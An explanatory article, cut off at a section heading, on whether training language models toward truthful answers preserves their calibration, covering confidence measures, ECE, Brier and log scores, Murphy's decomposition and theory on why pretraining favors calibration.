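# Does pushing language models toward truthful answers preserve or damage their calibration?

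## Truthful answers, confidence and calibration

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, give some false answers, and developers have many methods for making them rarer. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. A change that makes more answers true may improve calibration, damage it or leave it unchanged.

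Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, stating each as fact. His birthday is in autumn.

Suppose one reply had been "15 June, though I'd only give that 40%". The date would still be wrong, but the reader would have a reason to check it. Counting true answers misses this difference, because both replies score zero. "I don't know" also scores zero under the usual benchmark scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise similar model that admits when it is unsure.

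Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors and treat a hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. This only helps if the hedges reflect how likely each answer is to be wrong. If a model reported 40% confidence in every answer, including the ones it nearly always gets right, readers couldn't use that number to decide which answers to check.

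### How developers push models toward true answers

A truthfulness intervention is any change to a model's training, weights or activations intended to make its answers true more often or false less often. Most are part of post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which is trained only to predict text, into an assistant.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers, which raises the probability of answers like them. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model is trained to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), learns directly from the preference data.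 Reinforcement learning on checked answers gives a reward when an answer passes an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known correct answer. Training to abstain teaches the model to decline, for example by scoring "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer. Activation editing, also called steering, changes the model's internal activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector, and leaves the weights unchanged.

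A small change to the reward function can determine whether training penalizes abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a two-way reward that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, which penalizes admitting ignorance as much as answering falsely. Its three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for an error. According to *KARL* (2026), reinforcement learning on checked answers has become a dominant approach, and conventional training typically counts an abstention as a mistake.

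### Where a confidence comes from

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in several ways, and the choice of method affects the result.

Token probability is the most direct. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. If "15" gets 0.5 and "June" then gets 0.8, the date gets 0.4. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the entire answer, but less well for free text, where the probability of one answer is split among phrasings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

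In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by asking the model the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the largest group's share as the confidence. If 14 of 20 samples mean Paris, four mean Rome and two mean Berlin, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The three sampled answers about Kalai's birthday all differed, which suggests low confidence even though none of the replies expressed doubt.

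Researchers can also have a model grade its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and an answer it had proposed, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability of the token for "True", which they call P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but adding some made it much better calibrated.

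A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict whether a language model's answer will be right, using the model's activations instead of its output. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got each question right over repeated attempts. A good probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information when it writes. Training the probe also requires answers that someone has already marked.

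Token probabilities (including P(True)), probes and agreement among samples all measure *internal confidence*. *Stated confidence* is the certainty that the model expresses in its output, either as a number ("I'm 80% sure") or in words. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is asked for the 29th largest city in England and might reply "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". Both replies make the same claim, and Ji and colleagues measure the difference in certainty by the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing each reply. Abstention is a cruder signal of confidence, because a model either answers or abstains.

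### Moving one reading and not another

Miao and Ungar used steering to change a model's stated confidence without changing its accuracy. They asked Mistral-7B, another small open model, to rate its chance of correctly answering questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, without answering them. Adding a "confidence" vector to its activations, at strengths from −0.75 to +0.75, moved its average stated confidence from 34.5% to 94.5%. Its accuracy stayed the same because it answered the questions in a separate run without the vector. But when the model solved a problem and rated itself in the same run, steering the rating also lowered its accuracy.

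The independence holds in the other direction too. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), editing the activations at the position that produces the answer's first token had no detectable effect on the confidence the model then stated, but making the same edits at a position next to the answer had a large effect. The stated number is therefore not just a report of token probability. Developers can also train the number separately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Google model to state a percentage derived from ten of its own sampled answers. The planned version failed and a version modified afterwards worked, but the paper makes clear that this success is no evidence of a change in the model's underlying ability to judge itself.

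Fine-tuning can also affect different measures of a model's confidence differently. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines 12 confidence scores on six models after ordinary fine-tuning for translation, question answering and mathematics. Fine-tuning tended to make scores based on token probability overconfident and scores based on agreement among samples underconfident. The paper uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks answers by quality, which the rest of the literature usually treats as a separate property. By this measure, 112 of the 216 combinations of task, model and score got worse and 104 got better, and 90 of these changes were statistically significant. The fine-tuning wasn't aimed specifically at truthfulness, but the results mean that a claim about how training affects a model's confidence is incomplete unless it specifies the measure used.

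### Measuring calibration

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

To check this, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and plot the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence there. The plot is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's points fall below it, and an underconfident model's points rise above it. Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

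ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take ten answers, five given with 90% confidence and five with 40%, and put the dividing line between the two bins at 50%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 40% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. The model is overconfident in both bins, by 25 percentage points on average.

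Suppose an intervention now corrects one of the two errors in the top bin and changes nothing else. Accuracy there rises to 80%, the gap shrinks to 0.10, and ECE drops to 0.15. Calibration has improved, although the model's confidence has not changed. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for models of every size, and larger models had lower ECE because their accuracy was closer to that confidence level. An overconfident model that learns more facts will usually look better calibrated, even if it has not become better at flagging its mistakes.

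Researchers knew before the chatbot era that accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small, older image classifier, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

ECE is sensitive to where the bins fall, errors in marking and the choice of confidence measure. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, an exact-match test can reject a correct answer because the list of accepted answers omits a valid variant. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) measured the confidence of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, in several ways on the same TriviaQA questions. ECE was 0.140 for agreement among samples, 0.164 for the probability of "True", 0.068 for a stated number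 and 0.062 for stated phrases such as "highly likely". GPT-3.5 is now outdated, but the result is a reason not to assume that internal confidence must be more accurate than stated confidence.

### Calibration without discrimination

A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero. But its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to trust, because they are the same for right and wrong answers.

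This model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The constant-60% model scores 0.5. Before the correction, the ten answers in the table include four right and six wrong, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

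Those ten answers were badly calibrated, but the repair is trivial. Relabel every 90% as 60% and every 40% as 20%, and ECE falls to zero while AUROC stays at 0.71. No relabeling would rescue the constant-60% model, which has no differences in confidence to work with. This is why ECE alone is a poor guide to what an intervention has done: it can condemn a model whose numbers merely need rescaling and pass one whose numbers are empty. (The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, is sensitive to both failings.)

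In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues estimated how many correct answers a model loses when its confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining the questions it was least confident about, the model had to give up 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28%. The exact figures depend on the simulated spread of confidence, but the published AUROCs in their review mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions.

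*Faithful confidence* is a separate property. It is stated confidence that matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) score it as one minus the average gap between how decisively a reply makes each claim and how consistently the model's other samples agree with that claim. If 40% of samples give 15 June and the reply states 40% confidence in that date, the reply is faithful even though the date is wrong. The constant-60% model is calibrated, but it is unfaithful if its samples agree completely on some questions and vary widely on others. A model whose samples all repeat the same popular myth is faithful when it states the myth with certainty.

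### What could happen to calibration

Finding out what an intervention did requires measuring a model's stated and internal confidence on the same questions before and after it. Developers rarely publish either measure. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, often working with small open models, who have to distinguish three outcomes.

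The intervention may preserve calibration. In the birthday example, the model might give 15 June in 40% of its samples and state 40% confidence before the intervention. Afterwards, it might answer more questions correctly and become more confident on those, while the share of samples giving 15 June and its stated confidence in that date both stay low.

The intervention may instead damage the model's stated confidence but leave its internal confidence intact. The model then states 15 June as fact, or with 95% confidence, even though repeated samples still give many different dates. An ordinary user who sees only one reply can't detect this uncertainty, but someone who can draw repeated samples or read the activations can, and could perhaps train the model to express it.

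The worst case is damage to both internal and stated confidence. Every sample gives 15 June, the token probabilities are close to 1, and the model's stated certainty matches an internal certainty that is wrong. Rewriting the model's hedges would not help, because the internal signal they should express is gone. Confirming this takes more than one internal measurement, though, because a probe may still detect errors that token probabilities and repeated samples no longer reveal.

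## What the Brier and log scores reward

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a score for confidence that nobody can improve by reporting something other than the real chance of being right. Weather forecasters had this problem long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that marking schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", which meant forecasting whatever would earn the best mark instead of what they expected to happen. His solution was to have them state probabilities and to penalize the squared distance between each probability and the outcome. In his example of ten forecasts it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, while someone with no skill who said "30% chance of rain" every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no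 rain, so his figures are double those of the version researchers now use for yes-or-no events.)

For a language model, the event being predicted is that its answer is right. Let p be the model's confidence in its answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −log p if the answer is right, −log(1 − p) if it is wrong

The Brier and log scores are penalties, so lower is better, and researchers average them over many answers. Both work for stated and internal confidence, provided the confidence is a probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the log score to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

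### Why the best report is the true probability

Suppose an answer has probability q of being right. (Any particular answer is simply right or wrong, so in practice q means how often answers like it are right.) The expected penalty for reporting p is

q × (penalty for p if right) + (1 − q) × (penalty for p if wrong)

A scoring rule is proper if reporting p = q minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report does.

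For the Brier score, multiplying out gives

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reported probability affects the expected Brier score only through the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

For the log score, the expected penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope as p increases is

(p − q) ÷ [p(1 − p)]

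This is negative while p is below q and positive once p is above it, so the minimum is again at p = q.

The absolute error, |p − y|, looks like an equally sensible penalty, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

which is a straight line in p, and a sloping line has its lowest point at one end. If q is above one half, the best report is 1. If q is below one half, the best report is 0. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), use the same example, under the name "linear score", to show how a bad score pushes weather forecasters to the extremes.

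The table gives the expected penalties for a model that is right 70% of the time.

| Reported confidence | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

An appendix to *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes protecting calibration during RLHF with an extra reward equal to minus the absolute gap between the model's probability for its chosen option and that option's correctness (1 or 0). Sahoo points out that this reward is highest when confidence matches correctness exactly, which is true for any single answer. But over many answers that are right 70% of the time, the reward is highest when the model gives all of them 100%, which is the inflation the term is meant to prevent. Squaring the gap would fix this. Sahoo suggests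 the reward for future work and did not train a model with it.

Rewarding a model with the probability it assigned to the actual outcome has the same flaw, because for a right-or-wrong event that probability equals one minus the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery show that the equivalent rule for continuous quantities is improper too, "despite its intuitive appeal".

Plain accuracy is also a scoring rule in Gneiting and Raftery's terms. It gives a point when the option with the highest probability is correct. The rule is proper, because honest probabilities score at least as well on average as any others, but it isn't strictly proper, because other probabilities can score just as well. A model gets the same score whether it puts 51% or 99% on its top option, so accuracy rewards neither honest nor inflated confidence over the other.

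### How the two scores differ

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of proper scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that McCarthy characterized the family for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and that Savage used proper scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Savage described the family geometrically. For the Brier score, the expected penalty of an honest report, plotted against q, is the arch q(1 − q), which is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. If the report stays fixed at p as q varies, the expected penalty follows the straight line that touches the arch at p. That line is above the arch everywhere else, and the vertical distance between them is the extra expected penalty for misreporting. Any smooth arch that lies below its tangent lines in this way produces a strictly proper score.

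The choice of arch determines which misreports the score penalizes most. A reader might rely on an answer only if its confidence is at least some threshold t, such as 0.3 for settling a pub argument or 0.99 for checking a drug dose. For this reader, relying on a wrong answer incurs a loss of t, and discarding a right one incurs a loss of 1 − t. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that a proper score adds up these losses over all possible thresholds, with a certain weight on each. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score uses the weight 1 ÷ [t(1 − t)], so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5.

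The log score is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors made with near-certainty. A wrong answer at 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier score rises only to just under 1, but the log score doubles to 9.2. At 100%, the log score is infinite, and a single such answer makes the average infinite. Anyone who applies the log score to a model that sometimes states 100% has to cap the confidence first, and the result depends partly on the cap.

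### Splitting a score into its parts

A model might get a Brier score of 0.2 because its confidence is badly off, or because its confidence is accurate but differs little between right and wrong answers. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate these two causes. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* describes Murphy's derivation as lengthy, but the identity from the proof above gives a short one.

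Group the answers by confidence. Group k contains a share wₖ of all answers. They all have confidence pₖ, and a fraction aₖ of them are right. Let a be the model's overall accuracy. Within each group, the identity holds with aₖ in place of q, so the average Brier score there is (pₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² + Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)

The last sum equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of the group accuracies. Substituting that in gives Murphy's formula:

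Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, so a lower value is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies with confidence. It is zero if answers at every confidence level are right equally often, and otherwise it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

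In the previous section's table of ten answers, the 90% group was right 60% of the time and the 40% group 20% of the time. Reliability is 0.065, resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.065 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.265. Relabeling the groups as 60% and 20% reduces the reliability term to zero and doesn't change the other two.

Siegert's version of the decomposition compares the scores of the original confidence, the recalibrated confidence, and a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy. Reliability is how much recalibration improves the original score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated confidence scores than the constant. Uncertainty is the constant's score.

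Since this recipe only takes differences between scores, it works for the log score too. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved the general result for strictly proper scores on finitely many outcomes. For the log score it is

Log score = Σ wₖD(aₖ, pₖ) − Σ wₖD(aₖ, a) + H(a)

D(a, p) = a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

H(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a)

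D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which replaces the squared distance, and H is the entropy, which replaces a(1 − a). The three terms are again reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order.

### A more accurate model with a worse score

Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions with 90% accuracy and the other half with 50%, for an overall accuracy of 70%. It reports confidence of 0.9 on the easy half and 0.5 on the hard half, so it is perfectly calibrated. An intervention then raises overall accuracy to 77%, but the model now reports 0.99 for every answer. Someone then recalibrates it by replacing every 0.99 with 0.77.

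| | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.509 |
| After | 77% | 0.0484 | 0 | 0.1771 | 0.2255 | 1.067 |
| After, recalibrated | 77% | 0 | 0 | 0.1771 | 0.1771 | 0.539 |

(The three parts in the table are those of the Brier score.)

The intervention makes both scores worse, and the log score more than doubles because 23% of the answers are now wrong at 99% confidence. Recalibration removes that damage. The recalibrated model is perfectly calibrated and more accurate than the original, but it still scores slightly worse because its confidence no longer separates the answers that are more likely to be right from the rest. A model with constant, calibrated confidence would need about 78.3% accuracy to match the original's Brier score and 79.4% to match its log score. At 79% accuracy,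 its Brier score would be better than the original's and its log score would be worse. Bröcker thought it plausible that rankings would depend on the scoring rule in cases like this, where neither forecast contains all the information in the other.

Some readers would still prefer the recalibrated model. A reader with a threshold of 0.3 relies on every answer from either model, and so gets fewer errors from the recalibrated one, which is more accurate. The two models are equally useful at a threshold of about 0.58, where relying on a wrong answer is about 1.4 times as bad as discarding a right one. Readers with thresholds between 0.58 and 0.9 do better with the original model, because they can keep the answers that are 90% likely to be right and ignore the others. The original model gets a better Brier score only because the score averages over all these readers.

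Recalibration can't restore the lost resolution, just as relabeling couldn't help the constant-60% model. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) divide the loss that remains after recalibration into the part due to available information that the confidence leaves out and the part that no available information could remove. In their example, a forecaster gives 50% to two equally common kinds of case whose actual probabilities are 90% and 10%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but 0.16 of their Brier score of 0.25 comes from ignoring the difference between the two kinds.

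The constant 0.77 may conceal a remaining difference in accuracy between the easy and hard questions. Suppose the intervention left accuracy at 90% on the easy half and raised it from 50% to 64% on the hard half. Reporting confidences of 0.90 and 0.64 on the same answers would give a Brier score of 0.1602, which is better than the original 0.17. Reporting 0.77 throughout would obscure this improvement by giving a score of 0.1771. If a probe on the activations could still distinguish the two kinds of question, the information needed to report separate confidences would be available to the model. But if accuracy is now 77% on both halves, knowing which half a question belongs to cannot bring the score below 0.1771.

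### When the intervention changes the answers

A truthfulness intervention changes which of a model's answers are right, and so changes the event that the confidence is about, whereas a weather forecaster has no influence over the rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for the same set of situations, since otherwise differences in skill mix with differences in how predictable the events are. Running a model on the same questions before and after an intervention doesn't meet this condition if its answers have changed.

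Because of the uncertainty term, a model's Brier score can change with its accuracy even when its confidence stays equally uninformative. A model that always reports its exact overall accuracy as its confidence has no discrimination. If its accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, its Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. If accuracy then rises to 90%, the score improves to 0.09. A model that gets every question wrong and reports 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score of zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) built a training reward from the Brier score and added a separate point for a right answer. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the score only to the tokens that state the confidence.

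Resolution also changes when the answers change. In the case where accuracy on the hard questions rises to 64%, resolution would fall from 0.04 to 0.0169 even for a model that correctly reported 0.90 and 0.64. This happens only because the two halves have become more alike in accuracy, so the loss of discrimination is not a concern.

Training a model to abstain also changes which answers are scored. If the original model learned to decline every question in the hard half, its Brier score on the questions it answers would drop from 0.17 to 0.09, even though its accuracy and confidence on those questions had not changed.

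Meteorologists partly correct for differences in uncertainty with a skill score, defined here as one minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty term. In the worked example it is 0.19 before the intervention, −0.27 after it and 0 after recalibration. The skill score is easier to compare across models than the raw score. However, Gneiting and Raftery note that such skill scores are generally improper, although for the Brier score the benefit of hedging becomes negligible when there are many independent forecasts. The changes in resolution just described also affect the skill score.

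A raw Brier score also has no natural zero point for "no skill". Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a proper score averaged over separate forecasts can't give every constant forecast the same expected value. For a model with 77% accuracy, constant reports of 50%, 77% and 99% have Brier scores of 0.25, 0.1771 and 0.2255, and none of them helps a reader pick out the wrong answers. If researchers publish only Brier scores from before and after an intervention, readers can therefore interpret the main result in several ways. Publishing accuracy, reliability and resolution as well narrows the possible interpretations considerably.

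### ECE when a model is always certain

ECE has no uncertainty term, because it compares confidence with accuracy and nothing else. That doesn't make it safe for before-and-after comparisons. If a model reports 100% confidence in every answer, all its answers fall into one bin, and

ECE = 1 − accuracy = error rate

Each additional right answer lowers the ECE, even though the model's confidence is as uninformative as before. The ten answers in the previous section showed a milder form of this, where correcting one error lowered the ECE without changing the model's confidence.

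Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and then asked it to state its confidence. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and both ECE and the Brier score fell from 0.53 to 0.37, so calibration improved as measured by ECE. However, 0.37 matches the trained model's error rate, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 compared with 0.54 for the base model. The Brier score's uncertainty term barely moved, from 0.239 to 0.233, so almost all of the improvement in that score came from accuracy catching up with very high stated confidence.

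A model that starts out calibrated can become less calibrated while its Brier score improves. If a model reports 70% confidence on every answer and its accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, its ECE goes from 0 to 0.07, while its Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.182. Someone looking only at ECE would count this as damage, even though the only change is that the model is now more accurate than its stated confidence suggests.

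These problems also affect training methods that use ECE as a safeguard. Besides the absolute-error reward, Sahoo suggests limiting how far ECE may rise above the original model's during training. A model could satisfy any such limit by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its ECE would then be zero, but its confidence would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

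### How the bins affect ECE

ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on half of its answers and 50% on the other half, but is right 70% of the time on both. With all the answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so ECE is zero. With one bin for each confidence level, ECE is 0.20.

Adding more bins doesn't solve the problem. If each answer has its own bin, the accuracy in each bin is either 0 or 1, and ECE becomes the mean absolute error, the improper score that favors extreme reports. A perfectly calibrated model that reports 70% confidence in every answer would then have an ECE of about 0.42.

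Sampling noise raises ECE even when a model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin averages about 11 percentage points by chance. With 100 answers, it is still nearly four points. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these chance differences add up instead of canceling. An intervention that moves all of a model's answers into the top confidence bin can therefore lower ECE a little just by reducing this noise.

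Researchers often use bins of equal width, such as ten bins of ten percentage points each, but some of these bins may hold very few answers. Sahoo instead put equal numbers of answers in each bin and set the number of bins with a standard formula, which gave 11 bins for 1,000 questions. Using 15 or 32 bins did not change the ranking of the study's three models.

The number of bins mattered more in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), which also applies Murphy's decomposition to language models. On 842 questions, with 15 equal-width bins, ECE was 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.050 for a probe. With ten bins, the figures were 0.033 and 0.034, so the advantage of stated confidence almost vanished even though the answers and confidence values were the same.

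The Brier score needs no bins, but researchers usually bin continuous confidence values to calculate reliability and resolution. Siegert explains that the parts then add up to the score of the bin averages, which generally differs from the score of the original confidence values. His derivation defines the parts as differences between scores, so they add up exactly to the original score, but their sizes still depend on the recalibration method. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend a fixed method such as isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases as confidence rises. They fit the curve on data separate from the test answers.

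## What theory predicts for each training objective

The log score is also a training objective. During pretraining, a base model predicts a large body of text, and its penalty at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The sum of these penalties is the log score for the whole text, and their average is called cross-entropy.

Because the log score is strictly proper, a model that gave every continuation its true probability would have the lowest possible cross-entropy, and it would be calibrated. Real models don't reach that minimum. Training only searches the functions that a particular network can compute, and the best function in a restricted set can be badly calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. In its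 example, the outcome is always "no" when a measurement is below −1, always "yes" when it is above 1, and equally likely to be either in between. The true probabilities rise in steps, which an S-shaped curve can't match. The curve with the best log score is miscalibrated, although a flat line at 50%, which logistic regression could also have produced, is perfectly calibrated.

### Why predicting text favors calibration

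Calibration is a much weaker requirement than predicting the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper score, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if relabeling its outputs, such as changing every 70% to 60%, cannot improve its expected score.

When a calibrated predictor reports 70%, the event happens 70% of the time, and no other number would score better for those cases. If the predictor is miscalibrated, replacing some reported number with the actual frequency improves the score. For a model that reports 70% and is right 60% of the time, reporting 60% instead lowers the expected log loss from 0.696 to 0.673.

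Relabeling the probabilities that a miscalibrated model reports can therefore improve its Brier score. Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version for relabelings that change gradually with the reported probability. If no such relabeling could improve a model's Brier score by more than 0.0001, a smoothed measure of its calibration error is at most 0.01.

A deep network can compute gradual relabelings with a few extra layers, so they expect a well-trained network to have made these improvements already. This expectation doesn't apply to logistic regression, which has no extra layers. This part of their argument is a heuristic about training, not a theorem.

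The prediction also applies only to performance on new data. A network that memorizes a small training set can score very well on it while its score on new examples is still easy to improve. Błasiok and colleagues explain the overconfidence of older image classifiers such as ResNet this way. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch the log score on unseen text and stop training before it gets worse, while developers of image classifiers often watched the error rate and kept training as the log score got worse.

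### From the next token to the whole answer

Good calibration on the next token doesn't guarantee good calibration on answers, because the same answer can start with different tokens, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues extend the relabeling argument to groups of texts with the same meaning, where the model's confidence is the total probability of its most probable group.

Suppose this confidence is c, and the largest group is right in a fraction a of such cases. Multiply the probability of every text in that group by e^τ, where τ is a small number, and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. The expected log score changes by

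log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, confidence minus accuracy. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upward, no value of τ improves the score. If they differ, a small τ with the right sign improves the score. At 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best change multiplies the group's probability by about 0.64 and then rescales all the probabilities, which lowers the group's probability to 60%.

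Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping texts, a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with τ depending only on c, lowers its cross-entropy. They call the second property local loss optimality, "local" because the model may still be far from the best possible predictor.

They need two more steps to conclude that real base models are calibrated, and neither has a full proof. They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. In support, they cite a proof that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the best network of a slightly larger size would gain nothing from them. But training may not find that best network.

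Nakkiran and colleagues' argument also depends on the adjustment being easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make the answer "Paris" less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onward. Let g be the chance, after a given token, that the finished answer will belong to the largest group. The adjustment multiplies that token's probability by 1 − g + g·e^τ and then rescales. They prove that a small circuit can do this if it is given g, which shows that a network could represent the adjustment but not that training would find it.

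Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on its answers if it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct answer. A model can plausibly make this prediction for the capital of France, but not for a long mathematics problem that it can only solve by working through the steps. The conjecture therefore gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons before answering. Their experiments, described in the next section, mostly agree with the conjecture.

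The conjecture also assumes that the questions resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. If 90% of the relevant documents repeat a myth, the model minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 90%.

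Supervised fine-tuning usually minimizes cross-entropy too, so the same argument predicts calibration to the example answers instead of the pretraining text. Suppose the people who wrote those examples answered "I don't know" to the 10% of questions they found hardest. The model minimizes its loss by abstaining on the same questions, although it may know the answers to many of them and be wrong about others. A model calibrated to the examples therefore won't necessarily abstain on the questions it would get wrong.

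### Why rewarding right answers favors certainty

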